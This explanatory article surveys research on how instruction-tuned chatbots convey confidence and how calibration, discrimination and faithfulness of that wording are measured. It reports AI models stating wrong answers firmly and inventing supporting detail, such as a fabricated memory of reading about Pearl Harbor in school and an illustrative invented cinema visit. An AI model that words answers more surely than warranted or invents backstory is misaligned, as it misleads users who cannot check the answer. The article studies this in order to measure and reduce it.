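# Overconfidence and implicit confidence cues in instruction-tuned language models

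## How an answer shows confidence without giving a number

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on instruction-tuned language models. A language model generates text piece by piece, by repeatedly estimating which piece is likely to come next. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests and hold a conversation. People often ask chatbots questions whose answers they don't know, so they have nothing to check the reply against, and they rarely see a probability beside it. They judge the reply by its wording, including whether it contains a "maybe", how firm the tone is and how much detail surrounds the answer.

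Most models word their answers with more certainty than their accuracy justifies, a tendency researchers call overconfidence. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) recounts that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time. It used hedges such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, so its wording gave readers almost no way to tell which answers were correct.

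### One wrong answer, four ways

One question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset that researchers use to test models, is which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Here is the same wrong answer in four forms.

| Answer | Cues to confidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "*Batman Returns*. Confidence: 90%." | Numeric score | Explicit |
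| "I think it was *Batman Returns*, but I'm not too sure." | Hedges | Explicit |
| "It was *Batman Returns*." | No hedge, firm tone | Implicit |
| "It was *Batman Returns*, where Pfeiffer plays Catwoman. I remember seeing it on the big screen, with that song over the credits." | Firm tone, added detail, personal backstory | Implicit |

These are illustrations, but real models write in much the same way. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) put the question to Mistral-7B, a small open model, which named the film *I'm Your Woman* without expressing doubt. After further training meant to make its wording reflect its accuracy, the model answered "a Batman movie" and said it wasn't too sure. Both answers are wrong, but only the second gives the reader a reason to check.

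The labels in the table follow Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' distinction between explicit markers and implicit cues. An explicit marker states high or low confidence outright, in numbers or words, so "I'm 20% confident" is as explicit as "I'm 100% confident". An implicit cue suggests confidence without stating it, through an authoritative tone, extra facts about the subject or a story about how the speaker came to know. These stories are often invented. For example, Mistral-7B correctly answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December, but supported its answer with a made-up memory of reading about the event in school. The extra facts can also be true but irrelevant. Pfeiffer did play Catwoman, but that is not evidence of which film the song helped.

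Explicit verbal markers of confidence are either hedges, which express uncertainty, or strengtheners, which express certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, catalogued 105 different hedges and 76 strengtheners in the answers of nine models. An answer with neither, such as "It's Nouakchott" for the capital of Mauritania, is a plain statement, which researchers who score wording treat as confident rather than neutral. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a language model to rate the confidence a sentence expresses from 0 to 100, and to put a short, decisive answer without hedges near 100.

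Explicit statements of confidence can still be imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also took it to mean a higher probability when the outcome was deafness than when it was insomnia, though the two were equally common. Numbers are somewhat imprecise too. Listeners generally treat multiples of five as approximations, so the "90%" in the table is closer to "very likely" than to a measurement.

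Implicit cues can also signal doubt, as in the answer "Either *Batman Returns* or *Dangerous Minds*", which contains no hedge. The cues can vary independently, so researchers can test them separately. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment that combined little or much detail (citations, facts, figures) with hedged, neutral or assertive wording, giving six versions of each response.

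### How a model becomes instruction-tuned

A model acquires its way of writing in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised tuning, developers train the base model on example requests paired with suitable responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

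Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model little reason to hedge because it includes no direct feedback on whether an answer is right or how a listener would take it. RLHF adds human feedback, but raters respond to the whole answer, including its style, so any preference they have for firm answers can influence training along with their preference for correct ones.

### Why a firm, detailed answer passes for knowledge

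Readers bring to a model's answers the habits they learned from talking to people. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of those habits in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that conversation works because each side assumes the other is cooperating, and that cooperation involves a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should try to say what is true and not say anything for which they lack adequate evidence. Under the maxim of quantity, they should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.

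Grice's example shows how a listener can use the maxims to judge what a speaker knows. Someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague to be useful, but the listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and probably didn't name a town because that would have meant speaking without evidence. The listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

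Conversely, if the speaker had named a town, the listener would have concluded that the speaker had evidence for it. A reader who sees "It was *Batman Returns*" can reasonably conclude the same, because a cooperative speaker who was guessing would have said so. Detail strengthens this impression. Grice was unsure whether the rule against saying too much was needed, but he noted that surplus information can mislead because hearers assume there is some point to it. In the fourth answer, a reader would naturally take Catwoman and the cinema visit as grounds for the claim.

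Adding signals of certainty may make an answer less convincing. Grice also considers a speaker who is asked whether something is true and volunteers that it is certain, then lists the evidence. This can make the listener doubt that the speaker is so sure. On this account, "I'm 100% certain it was *Batman Returns*" could persuade less than the title alone.

Firm wording from a person is usually a decent sign that they know what they are talking about. Grice observes that people learn in childhood to follow the maxims, and that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. Ulmer and colleagues also review studies in which confident speakers lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. Neither restraint applies to a language model, which needs no more computation to invent a cinema visit than to state a true fact of the same length, and feels no embarrassment afterwards. Readers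 therefore have to rely on their own vigilance, which according to Ulmer and colleagues depends on judging how reliable the source is and how plausible the content is, but plausibility is hard to judge for someone who asked because they didn't know the answer.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements that expressed certainty. Experienced users, however, may have learned to discount a chatbot's confident tone.

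### Three kinds of confidence, and whether the answer is right

So far, "confidence" has referred to several things that need separate names. Suppose a model answers the Pfeiffer question twenty times, naming *Batman Returns* nine times and other films eleven times. It shows the user the answer "It was *Batman Returns*," and the user thinks this is 90% likely to be right.

The model's internal confidence in that answer is 9 out of 20, or 0.45. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses this method, which estimates confidence from agreement among repeated answers. Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, such as the letters A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice test. Both methods estimate how strongly the model's computation favours an answer, which does not establish that the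 answer is true.

Decisiveness, here close to 1, is how sure the answer sounds. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the response, but they have a second language model assign the score. Reader confidence, here 0.9, is the probability an actual person assigns. Despite their similar definitions, the two measurements can differ a good deal because the 2024 scoring method considers only explicit hedging. Adding the cinema visit to a plain statement may not change a score based on hedges, but it may well raise a real reader's confidence. Readers also disagree with one another, as the spread for "possible" shows.

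Correctness is the outside standard, and in this case the answer fails it.

An answer's wording can be more or less decisive than the model's internal confidence warrants. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, explain that assertive wording leads people to trust an answer too much when the model is internally unsure, while hedged wording makes them doubt good information when it is confident. An answer is faithful when its decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence. Explicit confidence scores offer little evidence of such a match. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, they compared these ratings with the models' output probabilities. The average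 correlation across individual answers was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Readers see only the wording of an answer, so if that wording is more or less decisive than the model's internal confidence warrants, their confidence can differ from the model's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate this with a multiple-choice question on which the model gives its chosen option, which is wrong, a probability of 0.46. A reader who sees only the model's explanation puts the chance that the option is correct at 0.95.

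Faithful wording would have helped that reader, but it would not help where the model's computation strongly favours a false answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this an "honest mistake". The answer sounds sure because the model's internal confidence is high, and the reader believes something false. Only more knowledge fixes that. A hedged guess with low internal confidence may also be correct, and a reader who takes the hedge seriously will then reject a correct answer.

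### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy on average, and underconfident if its confidence falls short. Checking this takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show whether 70% was the proper confidence to have in it.

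A model's internal confidence can differ from the confidence its wording conveys. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, with an average internal confidence of 75% and wording that sounds 95% sure, its internal confidence is 5 points too high and its wording is 25 points too high. Zhang and colleagues found that models' self-ratings differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models' output probabilities were also often close to 1, so the problem is not limited to wording.

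Readers need a model's confidence to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and calibration does not measure this. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish calibration from this property, which they call sensitivity and which is better known in machine learning as discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias illustrate the difference with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but 400 out of a thousand answers are wrong, and its confidence does not help a reader find them. Users of a chatbot that adds "I might be wrong" to everything it writes likewise cannot use that warning to tell which answers are wrong.

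A model could sound 95% sure whenever it is right and 90% sure whenever it is wrong, while being right 60% of the time. Its confidence would average 93%, making it grossly overconfident. But its discrimination would be perfect, so a reader who had learned that the less confident answers were the wrong ones could catch every error.

Real systems fall between these extremes, and weak discrimination makes confidence scores less useful even when calibration is good. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, with confidence scores patterned on published results. The scores of right and wrong answers overlap so heavily that the model could reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding less confident answers only if it also withheld 52% of its correct ones.

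## Measuring the gap between how sure an answer sounds and how often it is right

Researchers measure overconfidence by collecting hundreds or thousands of answers and comparing whether each is right, how sure it sounds and how strongly the model's computation favours it (internal confidence). They test calibration and discrimination by comparing wording with correctness, and faithfulness by comparing wording with internal confidence.

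### Collecting and grading answers

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied the full procedure to 16 models, using 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. They first asked every question without mentioning uncertainty, because a request to hedge would change the wording they wanted to measure. In separate runs, they added such a request to see how much the wording changed.

Liu and colleagues' other instructions called for short answers. For most mathematics problems, they asked for the final answer with minimal working, and for multiple-choice questions they asked for the letter or number of an option. Short answers are easy to grade, but they leave out most of the explanation and extra detail found in ordinary chatbot replies.

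A reply may make several claims with different degrees of confidence. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims but hedges only the year. Liu and colleagues therefore had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, break each reply into separate assertions. A reply that places a character in either the first or the second episode of a series yields two assertions, one for each episode. Replies such as "I don't know" contain no assertions.

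The same model then grades the reply against a list of accepted answers. A reply is correct if it "contains text semantically equivalent" to one of them, so "Either *Batman Returns* or *Dangerous Minds*" could count as correct. A study of answers that express doubt by listing alternatives would need a stricter rule.

Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that scores text in this way. The judge also rates decisiveness from 0 to 1. This rating requires the original reply because the extracted assertions no longer contain the hedges.

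### Estimating internal confidence

One estimate comes from token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the result shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* corrects for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 here and would still be 0.9 for a hundred such tokens. Paraphrase remains a problem, because "It was *Batman Returns*" and "The film was *Batman Returns*" split the probability of what is really one answer.

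Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Researchers show it the question and its answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and record the probability it assigns to "A". This takes only one more query and avoids the problem of paraphrase. However, the model is assessing a finished answer, so this probability may differ from how likely it was to give that answer.

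Liu and colleagues mainly estimated internal confidence from agreement across samples. They generated 20 further replies to each question and had the judge check every assertion against each of them. A reply counts as 1 if it agrees with the assertion, 0 if it conflicts, and one half if the case is unclear. If 12 replies agree, four are unclear and four conflict, internal confidence is (12 + 2)/20 = 0.70. The method works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, but it requires generating many extra replies.

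Liu and colleagues left the other estimates out of the main study because those estimates had matched decisiveness poorly in preliminary experiments. This reason is questionable, because choosing the estimate that best fits the wording tends to make models look more faithful than another estimate would.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the steps in two attempts at the same problem are hard to compare because the attempts may take different routes. Gani and colleagues therefore kept the working up to a given step, generated ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the step the model had originally written. They also estimated confidence in two other ways, one using token probabilities and one drawing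 on the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it processes text.

Across whole pieces of working, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence averaged 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but 0.10 with the agreement estimate, even though the texts were the same. A researcher using only one estimate could therefore find a substantial link between wording and internal confidence, or almost none, depending on which they chose.

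Faithfulness also requires both quantities to run from 0 to 1, and a given value must mean the same thing on both scales. The raw token score that Gani and colleagues used has no upper limit, so they divided it by 8, a number they chose after looking at the range of scores in early tests, and capped the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but it would become 0.60 if they had divided by 10. Changing the divisor would hardly affect the ranking of answers, but it would change the measured gap between their scores and the confidence expressed in their wording.

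### Comparing wording with correctness

Write dᵢ for the decisiveness of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For n answers, mean overconfidence is average decisiveness minus accuracy:

Overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − yᵢ)

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Eight sound 90% sure, and five of those are right. The other two sound 40% sure, and one of those is right.

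| Decisiveness | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Decisiveness minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.275 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.100 |

Average decisiveness is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.80 and accuracy is 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.20.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers that sound about equally sure, takes the size of the gap in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

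ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |average decisiveness in group k − accuracy in group k|

In this example, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.24. Researchers often compute ECE with internal confidence in place of decisiveness. Liu and colleagues did this, grouping answers into confidence ranges 0.1 wide.

The ECE is larger than the overconfidence because the two groups err in opposite directions. The firm answers sound too sure and contribute +0.22 to the average, while the hesitant ones don't sound sure enough and contribute −0.02. Overconfidence is the sum of these contributions, 0.20, and ECE is the sum of their absolute values, 0.24. ECE therefore can't distinguish a model that sounds too sure from one that sounds too hesitant. A model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 whether its answers all sound 0.8 sure or all sound 0.4 sure. Users would need opposite warnings in these two cases,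 so a study of overconfidence has to report the signed figure as well.

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in full). It is easiest to understand through pairs. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one sounds surer:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer sounds surer + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer sounds surer in five of them (0.9 against 0.4) and less sure in three (0.4 against 0.9). The other 16 are ties, and each counts as half, which adds eight. The AUC is therefore (5 + 8)/24, or 0.54. Chance would give 0.5, and an AUC of 1 would mean that every right answer sounds surer than every wrong one.

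Wording with an AUC of 0.54 would do very little to help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Internal confidence usually separates them better. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most AUCs fell between 0.70 and 0.85, which is still modest. Their simulated model had an AUC of 0.71 and had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95.

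Softer wording could remove the calibration error in the example without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the eight firm answers sounded 0.625 sure and the two hesitant ones 0.5, both overconfidence and ECE would be zero. The AUC would stay at 0.54 because the answers would still rank in the same order by how sure they sound.

### Comparing wording with internal confidence

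For a reply with N assertions, where dⱼ is the decisiveness of assertion j and cⱼ is the model's internal confidence in it, the faithfulness score is

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dⱼ − cⱼ|

If a reply makes three assertions with decisiveness 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and internal confidence 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0. They average 0.17, so faithfulness is 0.83. Only the second assertion is overstated. If the reply had contained nine faithful assertions instead of two, the score would have been 0.95, so a long reply can contain a seriously overstated claim and still score well.

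Averaging this score over a set of questions can also give a high result for a model whose wording never reflects its internal confidence. Suppose a model always sounds completely certain, and its internal confidence is 0.95 for nine answers in ten and 0.25 for the tenth. Its mean faithfulness is 0.88 because its internal confidence was high for most answers.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) dealt with this by introducing a binned score, cMFG. It sorts answers by internal confidence into ten equal ranges, or bins, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight:

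cMFG = (1/10) Σ (mean faithfulness in bin k)

Low-confidence answers, however few, now count as much as high-confidence ones. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness at each confidence level equals its internal confidence (0.1 where confidence is 0.1, for example), so its average across confidence levels is 0.5.

A cMFG score of 0.5 indicates wording unrelated to internal confidence only if the wording stays at an extreme of decisiveness, so Liu and colleagues interpret the score too broadly when they treat it as the result for a random level of decisiveness. If decisiveness stays fixed at d while internal confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, cMFG is 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²]/2, which is 0.5 when d is 1 but 0.75 when d is 0.5. If decisiveness is also drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1, cMFG is 0.67. In practice, wording often does stay at an extreme, since Liu and colleagues found average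 decisiveness close to 1 when they didn't ask models to hedge.

A developer using cMFG to judge an attempted fix could see the score rise from 0.5 to 0.75 merely because the model stopped sounding certain and began hedging every answer by the same moderate amount. Readers still couldn't tell which answers the model was less confident in. A rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which Liu and colleagues also report, would reveal this problem because uniform hedging doesn't vary with confidence.

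Empty bins can also distort cMFG. For answers with one assertion each, even the least faithful wording would score about 0.25 if every bin contained answers. But when Liu and colleagues estimated the internal confidence of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by asking it whether its answers were true, it scored 0.01, which suggests that most of the bins were empty. Gani and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful model whose internal confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 can score well below 1 because the lower bins are empty.

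Their alternative, cMFG*, puts an equal number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by wₖ, the width of the range of confidence it covers:

cMFG* = Σ (wₖ × mean faithfulness in bin k) / Σ wₖ

This fills every bin and leaves out confidence levels the model never reaches, but it loses the fixed reference point. A model that always sounds certain, and whose internal confidence is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, scores 0.9 on cMFG* without adjusting its wording. Scores on the two measures are therefore not comparable, and comparing two models on cMFG* also requires accounting for how widely each model's internal confidence ranges.

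### Calibration and faithfulness as targets

Faithful wording and calibrated wording can differ for the same answer. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 90% on a type of question that it gets right only 60% of the time. Faithful wording would sound 90% sure, while calibrated wording would sound 60% sure. The two match only if the model's internal confidence is calibrated.

Faithful wording is also a poor guide to whether a model's internal confidence is accurate. For each of 16 models, Liu and colleagues measured the correlation across question sets between cMFG and the ECE of the model's internal confidence. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. Since a higher ECE is worse, a positive correlation means that the model's wording tended to be more faithful on question sets where its internal confidence was less accurate.

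Yona, Geva and Matias favour faithfulness partly because it depends only on the state of the model, so a model could achieve it without knowing which of its beliefs are false. Faithfulness also gives each hedge a definite meaning, whereas calibration guarantees nothing about any one answer. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" would mean that it might well give a different one.

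The objection to measuring faithfulness is that readers want to know whether the answer is true, and few will interpret "I'm confident" as a prediction about repeated sampling. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample and states firmly still gets a perfect faithfulness score. Faithfulness is therefore a good test of whether the wording conveys the information available to the model. Calibration and discrimination measure whether that information is good enough to rely on, and both require an answer key.

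### Ways of scoring decisiveness

All of these measures except internal confidence require a number for how sure the wording sounds. The simplest way to get this number is from a list that assigns a value to each hedge and strengthener. Finding these words and phrases in an answer is easy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a language model extract them and checked 300 cases by hand. The model missed none, and 97% of what it extracted was correct.

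Assigning the values is harder, since people disagree about what hedges mean and models use them inconsistently. Liu and Cohan derived the values from each model's own usage. For each marker, such as "I think", they averaged a model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used that marker, then used the average to predict its internal confidence in new sentences with the same marker. Across 13 models, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on questions of the same type, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on questions of a different type. So "I think" may accompany quite different levels of internal confidence in science and trivia, for example. Liu and Cohan also told the models to use at most one marker per sentence, but an ordinary reply might contain "I'm fairly sure it could be", which no list of single markers can score properly.

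Trained scorers learn from texts that people have rated. In 2024, Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 people rate the assertiveness (another name for decisiveness) of 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings. Its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier scorers, one of which had been trained only on news and scientific articles.

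Part of that advantage came from using a more capable model. When Ghafouri and colleagues trained GPT-4o on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth, its error averaged about 1.08 on their standardised scale, compared with 1.26 for GPT-4o given only instructions. After similar retraining that excluded Reddit arguments, the older scorer had an error of 4.26 on them.

Most recent work gives an untrained judge written instructions and a few scored examples. Its agreement with people depends heavily on the instructions, the model and the type of text, as these correlations with human ratings show.

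| Scorer | Texts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 scoring method of Yona, Aharoni and Geva, retested by Liu and colleagues | 300 short answers with hedges | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Liu and colleagues | 300 short answers with hedges | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Liu and colleagues | 800 texts from Ghafouri and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gani and colleagues | 300 short answers with hedges | 0.88 |
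| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gani and colleagues | 759 texts from Ghafouri and colleagues | 0.63 |

The number of texts a judge model scores at once can change how closely its scores match human ratings. Gani and colleagues also tested a cheaper judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on the short answers. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.44 when it scored one text at a time and 0.83 when it scored 20 together.

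A high correlation on short answers mainly shows that the judge can rank familiar hedges correctly. The researchers inserted hedges into these answers and, without having people rate the results, compared the judge's scores with an existing survey in which people gave probabilities for the hedges alone. The judge's instructions also included example sentences whose scores match the survey's values for "probably", "about even", "we doubt" and "little chance".

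A simulated listener is a language model that stands in for the reader. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses three small models, each of which rates a reply three times, and treats the spread of the nine scores as disagreement among readers. It then measures how far learning the truth would shift those readers' beliefs, with a heavier penalty for a wrong answer if they all found it convincing. The paper calls this measure "faithfulness divergence", although the measure compares wording with correctness, not with internal confidence. The approach accounts for the fact that one sentence can convey different things to different people, but three models may not disagree the way people do. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use a simulated listener for training as well as for scoring.

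All these methods are measured against human raters, who also disagree with one another. Among the 14 people who scored the 800 texts, each person's ratings correlated with the group's average at between 0.50 and 0.81. A judge with a correlation of 0.68 is therefore about as close to the average as a typical rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared their trained scorer's predictions with ratings from the public. GPT-4 explained whether political statements were true or false, and GPT-4o rewrote each explanation in a less assertive version and a more assertive one. In the United States, 467 people rated four explanations each. The scorer's predictions correlated at 0.55 with their ratings, but at only 0.064 with what the study calls internal certainty.

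The correlation of 0.55 depends heavily on the deliberate differences between versions. Among the less assertive versions alone it was 0.04, so the scorer could distinguish them from the more assertive ones but could not rank them. The rewriting also partly explains the figure of 0.064, because GPT-4o changed the tone as instructed, regardless of how certain the original model had been. For explanations in the main dataset, which were not rewritten this way, the correlation was 0.3, which is still weak but not close to zero. "Internal certainty" was also a score that the model gave when prompted, which the researchers then adjusted to fit its accuracy. It is closer to a corrected explicit marker than to an estimate from probabilities or repeated answers.

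The raters judged how assertive a text sounded, which is slightly different from how likely they thought it was to be right. One scored example in the judge's instructions is an angry comment that a climate sceptic's opponent, "Simpson", "lives in a fact-free world". It gets 0.78 for assertiveness, but few readers would give it a 78% chance of being true. Steyvers and colleagues asked people directly how likely they thought an answer was to be right.

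### When a model declines to answer

Abstentions are hard to fit into any of these scores. Liu and colleagues instructed their judge to give a decisiveness of 1.0 to any reply that avoids the question, so "There is not enough information" scores the same as "The answer is 100." This is somewhat logical, because a reply can firmly state that the answer is unknown. But if a researcher includes those scores in an average, admitting ignorance looks like overconfidence. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example also declined two further questions, and a researcher recorded both as wrong with a decisiveness of 1. Average decisiveness would rise to 0.83, accuracy would fall to 0.50, and overconfidence would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

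Liu and colleagues avoid this in cMFG by leaving abstentions out, which made little difference in their study because abstentions never exceeded 5% of replies. With a model that abstains more often, leaving them out can change the measured gap. If the model in the example declined the three questions it had answered firmly and wrongly, it would be right on six of the seven it still answered. Its overconfidence of 0.20 would become underconfidence of 0.10, although the wording of those seven answers had not changed. Yona, Geva and Matias recommend reporting accuracy over all questions alongside accuracy over attempted ones, here 0.60 and 0.86, so that readers can see when a model scores better only because it answers fewer questions.

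Some questions have no answer, and the correct response is to decline. Almost a third of the questions in SelfAware, one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used, are unanswerable. But by their extraction rules, the reply "unanswerable" contains no assertions, so a model gets no credit for it under cMFG.

### Judges that look for hedges

Liu and colleagues, and later Gani and colleagues, adapted their judge's instructions from the ones Ghafouri and colleagues gave human raters. Both versions define assertiveness as "how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments". The judge's version adds an instruction to "pay special attention to the usage of any hedging modifiers" and ranks several pairs of hedges. It does not mention length, added facts, citations or personal stories.

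The scored examples show the same thing. In one, a sentence begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" and names a novelist as the director of a film. This is a confident claim that the novelist directed it, but its score is 0.129, close to the survey's value for "little chance". A judge that follows this example will score the phrase rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

Added detail can hardly affect the score. "The answer is 100." already scores 1.0, the top of the scale. By the same standard, "It was *Batman Returns*" would score at or near 1, which leaves little or no room for the version with Catwoman and the cinema visit to score higher. The extraction step can also remove detail before scoring. In one example, a reply says "I think the answer is 3" and then adds that people can vote when they turn 18. The extracted assertion is only that the answer is 3.

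The estimate of internal confidence can likewise fail to penalise invented detail. Liu and Cohan lower their estimate of a model's confidence in a sentence only when other sampled replies contradict it. If a model makes up a memory of seeing the film and no other sample mentions a cinema, nothing contradicts the memory, so it receives an internal confidence of 1. Its firm wording matches that score, and the fabrication counts as perfectly faithful.

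These figures don't settle whether Gemini judges overlook confidence cues other than hedges. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human ratings less well on long texts than on short hedged answers, as we would expect if it overlooked other cues. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well on both, and the long texts also differ from the short answers in subject and tone. A direct test would add detail to an answer without changing its hedges, then compare the change in the judge's score with the change in the probability that human readers assign to the answer.

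## How tone, hedges and plain statements affect readers

A judge model can estimate how sure an answer sounds, but measuring how the wording affects readers' beliefs requires studies with people. People generally take a speaker's confidence as evidence that the speaker knows the answer, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Researchers studied this habit in people judging financial advisers, work partners and witnesses before anyone tested it with chatbots.

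### Why confidence persuades

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the heuristic to a theory by Thomas and McFadyen. The theory assumes that speakers sound surer when their information is stronger, and that listeners give more weight to speakers who sound sure. Two people who want the same outcome can then pool what they know without spelling out all their evidence, because the one with weaker information gives way. The theory does not cover people whose interests conflict. For example, a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years is unlikely to persuade a buyer by confidence alone. Readers have no obvious reason to be as wary of a chatbot, although its wording may have little to do with the strength of its information.

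People can find confidence persuasive even when it is excessive. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also tended to think the overconfident adviser was more knowledgeable and, in the experiment that tested this, had made more correct predictions. Extreme probabilities are poor evidence of more correct predictions, because an adviser who gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and one who gives it a 65% chance have both predicted a rise, and will either both be right or both be wrong about the direction.

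However, following a confident partner often helps. Pulford and colleagues ran experiments in which pairs of students earned the most money if both picked the same correct option. In one, the partners looked at the same nine faces, and each had a composite picture of a suspect that the other couldn't see. One composite closely resembled the right face, and the other resembled none of the nine. In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor composite picked the right face 7% of the time. People with the poor composite picked it 60% of the time after talking to a partner who had the good one.

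When Pulford and colleagues used simple shapes instead of faces, the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials. They found similar effects whether pairs talked face to face or by instant message, so people can convey confidence through text alone. These experiments do not isolate the effect of confidence, though, because the better-informed partners could also describe their evidence and tended to suggest an answer first.

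*When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) analyzed nearly 12,600 rounds of an online game in which teams work out where a set of street photographs comes from. Each player first guessed alone and estimated how precise the guess was. More confident players influenced the team's answer more than equally accurate teammates did. Teams also generally did worse when their most accurate member was less confident than their least accurate one. Confident players put forward more ideas, so their influence may come partly from saying more rather than from sounding surer.

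### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. In one of the team's experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

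The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something false. Tenney and colleagues conclude that listeners try to judge how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and use confidence as a guide until they have evidence of this. This protects listeners only if they discover the error, which chatbot users may never do.

### How much readers rely on particular phrases

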